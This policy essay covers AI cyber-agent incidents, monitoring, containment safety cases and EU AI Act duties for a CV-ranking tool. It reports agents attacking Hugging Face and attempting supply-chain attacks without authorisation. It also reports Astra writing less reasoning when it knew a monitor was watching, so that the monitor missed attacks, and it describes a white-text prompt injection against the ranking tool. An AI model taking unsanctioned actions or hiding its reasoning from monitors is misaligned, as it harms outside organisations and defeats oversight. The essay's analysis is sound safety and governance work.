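Only about one in 567 requests that the filter stops is harmful. After the second check, the share rises to one in seven. The true share would probably be lower, because both checks can flag a legitimate request from a vaccine researcher.

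A developer's response should therefore depend on the strength of the evidence. A wrongful refusal wastes a few minutes of a user's time, so a developer can refuse on weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence to ban an account or inform the police. In this example, human reviewers would read 545 requests rather than 47,000, which is practical, and they could check what else each account had requested.

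### Who the operator is

The operator of an AI agent is harder to identify than the operator of an aircraft or a driverless taxi, because several parties share the role. A user sets the goal, a business may have built the agent into its own product, and the developer monitors it remotely for dangerous behaviour.

OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions can pause a task, and some products then prompt the user to decide whether the agent should continue. The user's role is then similar to that of a Waymo remote assistant. In OpenAI's test on the browser, Astra worked for 29 hours and could use up to 64 subordinate agents, which is probably too much work for one person to follow. Even OpenAI's specialists realised only afterwards that Astra had attacked a version of the browser without some of its usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to succeed against the normal version.

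A business using Astra has to know which interface it is using, because the monitor does not cover one of those available to businesses. For certain requests on another, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the agent. Where OpenAI does not supervise the agent, the business has to do so.

To join Daybreak Blue, people verify their identity and turn on stronger account security. These requirements keep out impostors but do not show that an applicant can supervise an agent. A test with planted errors would show this. The applicant would watch an agent work on a practice network. The agent would occasionally try to leave the area it had permission to test, and the applicant would have to stop it in time.

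### Agents that attacked real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of problems in which a model turns a known flaw into a working exploit. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off its normal safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Testers do this to measure a model's full ability, but it also leaves a dangerous agent least restricted during the test. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the normal safeguards would have prevented the attack.

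During one of AISI's own routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI's investigation concerned Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which had attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack that tampers with a component other people's software depends on. Since AISI's job is to test dangerous models, the incident is good evidence that expertise in testing does not guarantee safe containment.

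Nobody in these cases asked the agents to attack outsiders. OpenAI therefore treats unauthorised action by a model as a separate danger from misuse by people. Checking a user's identity does not protect against it, because the user may be honest. Classifiers that block harmful cyber work can help whether a person or the model is responsible, but OpenAI relaxes them for approved defenders and switches them off in some tests. An agent with permission to attack a practice system is also harder to monitor, because much of its authorised work looks like an attack.

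OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave the attack and Astra's growing ability as reasons to strengthen its monitoring and containment. It improved the isolation of its training systems, extended monitoring to all work in which Astra uses tools, and required models to pass behavioural tests before staff could use them. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. A newer version of ExploitGym also keeps the test environment offline throughout. In October, AISI described changes to its own test environment and acknowledged that some work remained.

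OpenAI also built a test modelled on the attack, which gave agents very hard problems and left a tempting but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the target in 59.6% of cases and solved the assigned problem honestly in only 0.3%. Astra never tried to break in, and it solved 1.3% honestly. In September, however, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests differ, so both results can be true. Training may remove the behaviour that caused the last incident but leave a related one in place.

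The monitor is the second line of defence. It reads an agent's written reasoning and its actions, but it runs while the agent is acting, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the forbidden target and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote down less of that reasoning, and the monitor missed more of the attacks. A monitor that could also see the actions caught all of them. Monitoring should therefore cover what an agent does and never rely on its reasoning alone.

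### Safety cases for training

The Hugging Face attack happened before release, so developers now have to ask whether a model is safe to train and test, as well as whether it is safe to release. AISI has worked on safety cases for advanced AI since 2024, and it applies the term to both training and use. As with driverless taxis, the developer has to connect a safety claim to evidence.

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. AISI published a template for this argument in November 2024, using cyber attacks as the example, but the argument no longer works for a model like Astra. The developer has to argue instead that the model can't reach anything important or wouldn't try to, and that someone could stop it if both assumptions failed.

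Behavioural tests alone cannot support this argument. Suppose a training run includes 10 million attempts at tasks, and the developer wants less than a 1% chance of an escape during the run. The risk per attempt must then be below one in a billion, and by the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion test attempts without an escape. OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, covered about 50,000 tasks. None received the most severe flag for misbehaviour, which rules out only a rate above about one in 17,000.

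The safety case therefore has to rest mostly on containment. A computer with no physical connection to the internet gives strong protection however the model behaves. Many training tasks need some connection, though, and the safety case should list each connection with the reason for it and the name of the person who can cut it. OpenAI now encrypts stored copies of Astra, and its monitoring system alerts staff who can stop a task. A good safety case would also include regular drills that measure how long staff take to do so.

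### Objections to restricted access

Some critics argue that restrictions achieve little because anyone can download and alter open-weight models. An attacker can remove the safeguards from such a model, and no company can revoke the attacker's access. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the newer gap also applies to Astra, open-weight models could match it between about January and April 2027.

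A delay of a few months still helps, but only if software maintainers use it to fix flaws and users install the fixes. Astra found previously unknown flaws in important software, and OpenAI reported them to the maintainers. Developers can also build some protection into open-weight models by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on protein models and found that it worked, although further training might undo it.

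Restricting access to specialist biological software also offers less protection if a general agent can recreate much of the software from a published description. Without its safeguards, Astra rebuilt six published biological AI models, and its versions reached 83% of the originals' performance on average, according to SecureBio's results in the system card.

Defenders object that they need to show a flaw is dangerous before a busy maintainer will repair it, and the public version of Astra refuses most requests to build the necessary demonstration. OpenAI expected the safeguards to disrupt work more at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might interrupt tasks with no obvious link to security. Vetted access solves this for those who obtain it, but it began with a small group of testers, and a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may find it harder to qualify than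 a large security company. OpenAI could publish how many applicants it rejects and how long approval takes, so that outsiders could judge whether the burden is reasonable.

The most serious objection is that developers assess their own systems. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose most of the tests, and decided that its safeguards were good enough. It published only a summary of its safeguards report, partly because the full version could help attackers. OpenAI did give several outside testers access and disclose unwelcome results, including the decline in monitorability. But AISI had limited time and could not finish testing how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent, and OpenAI released the model anyway. None of the outside testers had the power to block the release, whereas the FDA kept IDx-DR off the market until it had seen the trial results.

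## The EU AI Act, which asks for all three

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a European Union law on artificial intelligence in nearly every sector except defence. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, which need evidence of effectiveness, competent operators and protection against misuse. Authorities can order a company to correct such a system or withdraw it from the market, a power that none of GPT-6 Astra's outside testers had. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

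### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system in its work and is what earlier sections call the operator. The Act uses "operator" more broadly, to cover providers, importers and distributors as well, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

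A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent check under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Cars, aircraft and drones have their own safety laws, and lawmakers are to add the Act's requirements to those laws. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group, so the warehouse robot from the first section would fall under machinery law, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028.

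The example in this section is a tool that scores job applications and lists the highest first. A software company sells it, and a retail chain uses it to choose whom to interview. The chain cannot avoid the high-risk rules by leaving the final decision to a recruiter, because human involvement does not affect the classification under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, which the provider's sales material helps to define. A provider that advertises the tool as a replacement for recruiters cannot rely on a manual that describes it as an aid.

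If the chain instead uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank the applicants, the chain probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a new purpose. The chatbot's developer would normally have to supply documentation and access for testing, but under the Omnibus it need not if it has clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. The chain could then be responsible for tests it cannot carry out.

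### Accuracy, with a threshold that the provider chooses

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Robustness means that the system copes with errors and unusual input, such as a badly scanned CV. Under Article 9, the provider must test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance to suit the intended purpose. These are in effect acceptance thresholds, but the Act gives no figures for them, so the provider decides what performance is acceptable.

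The provider of a ranking tool first has to decide what accuracy means, since nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. It could ask three experienced recruiters to read 1,000 old applications without seeing the tool's scores and pick out the strong ones. If they pick 100 and the tool places 85 of these among its top 200, its recall is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 91%. With a threshold of 80%, the tool would pass on the estimate but fail on the lower end of the interval, and the Act does not specify which of these must meet the threshold. The recruiters' judgement is also an imperfect standard, because a tool that reproduces their prejudices will score well.

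An average can hide differences between groups. If 60 of the strong applicants were men and 40 were women, and the tool selected 54 of the men (90%) and 31 of the women (77.5%), the gap would be 12.5 percentage points. With so few people, the confidence interval would run from about 2 points in the women's favour to 28 points in the men's, so the provider could not tell whether the tool discriminates. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would run from 8 to 17 points in the men's favour, clear evidence that the tool favours men. The Act requires providers to examine their data for bias, but it does not set a sample size or a maximum acceptable gap.

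Testing for bias based on ethnic origin or disability requires sensitive personal data. The Omnibus allows providers and deployers to use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases, if no other data would suffice and they delete it afterwards.

### Foreseeable misuse and the instructions for use

Article 3 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Article 9 requires providers, as part of risk management, to estimate the risks of such misuse as well as those of normal use. They must first reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control what remains, and inform or train the deployer. Without this order, a provider could print a warning instead of changing the software, because a warning is cheaper.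 The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act again sets no numerical threshold.

The provider of the ranking tool should foresee at least four misuses:

- A busy recruiter reads the first 20 applications and rejects the rest unseen. The tool could mix a few lower-ranked applications into the first page.
- The chain uses the tool for jobs or languages that the provider never tested. The tool could refuse to give a score.
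- Managers use the scores to decide whom to promote. The tool could accept only applications for an open vacancy and hide the scores once someone has the job.
- Applicants have a chatbot write CVs that closely match the advertisement, so that nearly everyone scores well. The provider could repeat its accuracy test with such CVs.

An applicant might also hide an instruction in white text telling the tool to award the top score. Article 15 covers this attack more directly, because it requires protection against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's output. The provider therefore needs skilled testers to try such tricks, as well as ordinary recruiters to try the tool.

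The provider passes its findings on to the employer in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must include the tool's intended purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, the circumstances that could create risks (including foreseeable misuse), and the arrangements for human oversight. If the provider states that it tested the tool on German-language applications for shop and office jobs, the employer knows that it has no evidence of how well the tool works on applications from lorry drivers in Poland.

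The Omnibus is more specific about one kind of misuse. From 2 December 2026 it bans the sale of systems that can readily produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union regards safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to bypass them. Article 9 has no equally explicit test for the safeguards in a ranking tool.

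### Human oversight and the people who provide it

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the Act's passage on oversight, which is meant especially for risks that arise in normal use or foreseeable misuse and persist despite the other requirements. The full text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

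The Act's awareness requirement is modest, and an on-screen reminder to recruiters not to rely too heavily on the scores might satisfy it. Such a reminder may not prevent over-reliance, since even doctors with 20 hours of AI training did worse when the AI advice they received contained planted errors.

Overriding a system can also take several forms. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes levels of intervention that apply well to recruitment. A recruiter might reject a ranking, move one applicant up the list, change a criterion for one vacancy, test the effect of such a change, or change the criterion for later vacancies of the same type. If the tool marks down everyone who has taken a career break, a recruiter who can only move single applicants will have to correct the same error each time. Herrmann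 argues that intervention should be the exception, and that people should replace or reconfigure an AI system that needs it routinely. The chain could therefore count its overrides, since a high rate suggests a poor tool and a rate close to zero may mean that nobody is reading the applications.

Article 26 requires the chain, as the employer, to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The chain must make sure the data it enters are relevant, monitor how the tool performs, stop using it if it presents a risk, and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool.

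The article sets no pass mark for competence and no minimum time for a review. A recruiter with two hours to review 400 applications has 18 seconds for each, which is too little for real oversight, however well trained the recruiter is. The chain could test whether its recruiters catch errors by deliberately ranking some strong applications low, as long as it corrects the rankings before it rejects anyone. The Act does not require such a test. National authorities may make the duty more specific, and Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14.

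### AI literacy after the Omnibus

Article 4 covers all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk, and has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the people who operate and use AI for them, but now requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" of those people. They must still consider their staff's knowledge and training, the context of use, and the people on whom they use the system. A new sentence clarifies that they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of member states' representatives must recommend common objectives.

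The European Union justifies the change by saying that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. That is a fair point for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menus. But the duty now requires effort rather than results, so the retail chain could probably comply by showing its recruiters a short video, even if they learned nothing from it.

The stricter duty in Article 26, which the Omnibus did not weaken, will require recruiters who oversee a ranking tool to have the necessary competence starting in December 2027. Until then, the Act requires no particular level of competence from people who use such a tool to help decide who gets an interview.

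### After the sale

Under Article 72, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. This resembles the IEEE's recommendation to pool results. It could reveal that the tool undervalues applicants over 55, which a single shop would probably never notice. The Omnibus dropped the compulsory template that had been intended for the written plan. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin.

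National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules. If the same company developed both the ranking tool and the general-purpose model inside it, the Commission's AI Office supervises that company instead. An inspector could ask for evidence like this:

| Duty | Who bears it | What an inspector could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and testing (Articles 9 and 15) | Provider | A test plan dated before the first result, and the results for each group |
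| Foreseeable misuse (Articles 3 and 9) | Provider | The list of misuses, the safeguard against each, and reports from customers |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | The manual, to compare with the sales brochure |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | A demonstration in which a recruiter overrides and stops the tool |
| Competent overseers (Article 26) | Employer | Training records, written authority to override, and the time allowed per vacancy |
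| AI literacy (Article 4) | Both | Records of courses or guidance for staff |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Provider, with data from employers | The monitoring plan and the latest analysis |

The date on the test plan is important because it shows whether the provider set its threshold before it saw the result.

### Self-assessment, standards and fines

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a system meets the high-risk requirements. The provider of a ranking tool does this itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. Of the systems on the list of sensitive uses, only biometric ones, such as remote face recognition, may need an independent assessor, called a notified body. Medical devices often need one under their own law.

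Harmonised standards are meant to make the assessment easier. They are technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Providers may use other methods, but they must then show that those methods are good enough.

The standards are late. The Commission asked in May 2023 for them to be ready by April 2025, and the standards organisations missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The first, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. A quality management standard describes how a company should organise its work, so it does not help the provider decide whether 85% recall is enough. Later standards may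 specify how to measure accuracy without setting a threshold.

Who writes these documents has therefore become a public issue. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls on the Commission to make the process more open in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. If a standards committee defines an acceptable gap between men and women, its decision will be political as well as technical.

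A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act: Guidance On Classifying High-risk AI Systems*. For large companies the maximum is the higher of the two figures, so one with a turnover of €2 billion can be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the maximum is the lower figure, and the Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size up. The maximum for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million therefore fell from €15 million to €3.6 million.

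### The case for and against delay

The duties for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The European Union gives two main reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and countries were slow to set up national authorities. Companies would have had to guess what "appropriate" means and perhaps repeat the work once the standards appeared, a burden that would have fallen most heavily on those trying hardest to comply. Authorities in different countries might also have interpreted the same words differently. The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* reports that the Commission missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are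 high-risk, and that some governments struggled to appoint enforcers.

But employers already use AI to sort applicants. Discrimination and data protection laws protect those applicants in the meantime, but someone ranked 300th rarely has reason to suspect the software. Providers can also do much of the work without a harmonised standard, such as writing down a threshold, listing likely misuses and testing the tool on men and women. Companies that prepared for August 2026 have paid for that work earlier than their competitors, and postponing one deadline may encourage them to expect another delay. Legal 500 warns against expecting one, because the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards.

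The delay also enlarges an existing exemption. If a provider sells the first copy of its tool on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but tools that only private employers use have no such deadline. The exemption spares companies from redesigning products they have already sold, but it also gives them a reason to release a tool early and then avoid improving it. Most software changes often enough to lose the exemption eventually, though providers and inspectors may disagree about which changes are significant.

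The argument for delay is stronger for medical devices than for the ranking tool. A device maker may need a notified body with the authority and staff to assess AI, and it cannot create one. The provider of a ranking tool assesses its own product and could have started with imperfect guidance.

### Vague levels, self-assessment and cost

Critics object that words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" leave the most important decisions to the companies. Defenders usually reply that no single figure could suit both a ranking tool and a heart monitor, and that a number in a law soon becomes outdated. Critics also object that providers of most listed systems check their own compliance. Defenders answer that outside assessment of every system would be slow and expensive, and that inspectors can demand the evidence later.

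Each reply is reasonable on its own, and earlier sections contain a precedent for each. The FDA's rule for eye-screening software sets no minimum sensitivity, but FDA staff review the evidence before a company can sell a new device. EU makers of the lightest drones may assess their own products, but they do so against fixed limits, such as a weight of 250 g and a speed of 19 m/s. But the provider of a ranking tool both chooses the threshold and decides whether the tool has met it. No one else would be involved without an inspection, a complaint or a lawsuit, and some countries were slow to appoint inspectors.

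Human oversight does not fill this gap, because the employer has to appoint competent people to oversee the tool but never has to show that they catch its errors. Green's objection to untested oversight therefore applies.

Small providers complain about cost. If tests and documents cost €200,000, a provider with 2,000 customers pays €100 per customer, while one with 20 pays €10,000. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps use a simplified form for their technical documentation. It also extends simpler quality management, previously available only to the very smallest firms, to small and medium-sized companies that have no partner or linked enterprises. Such relief should have limits, because an applicant loses just as much when a small company's tool wrongly rejects them. Simpler forms are easy to justify, but it is hard to justify testing on a smaller sample,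 since the example above needed thousands of applications to reveal a large gap between men and women.

The EU database may be a useful check. Providers of tools like this one must publish their instructions for use there, and those instructions must state the tool's accuracy. Employers, trade unions and journalists can then compare competing products if the companies measure accuracy in the same way. A standard that fixed the method of measurement would make this possible, even if it left every threshold to the provider.
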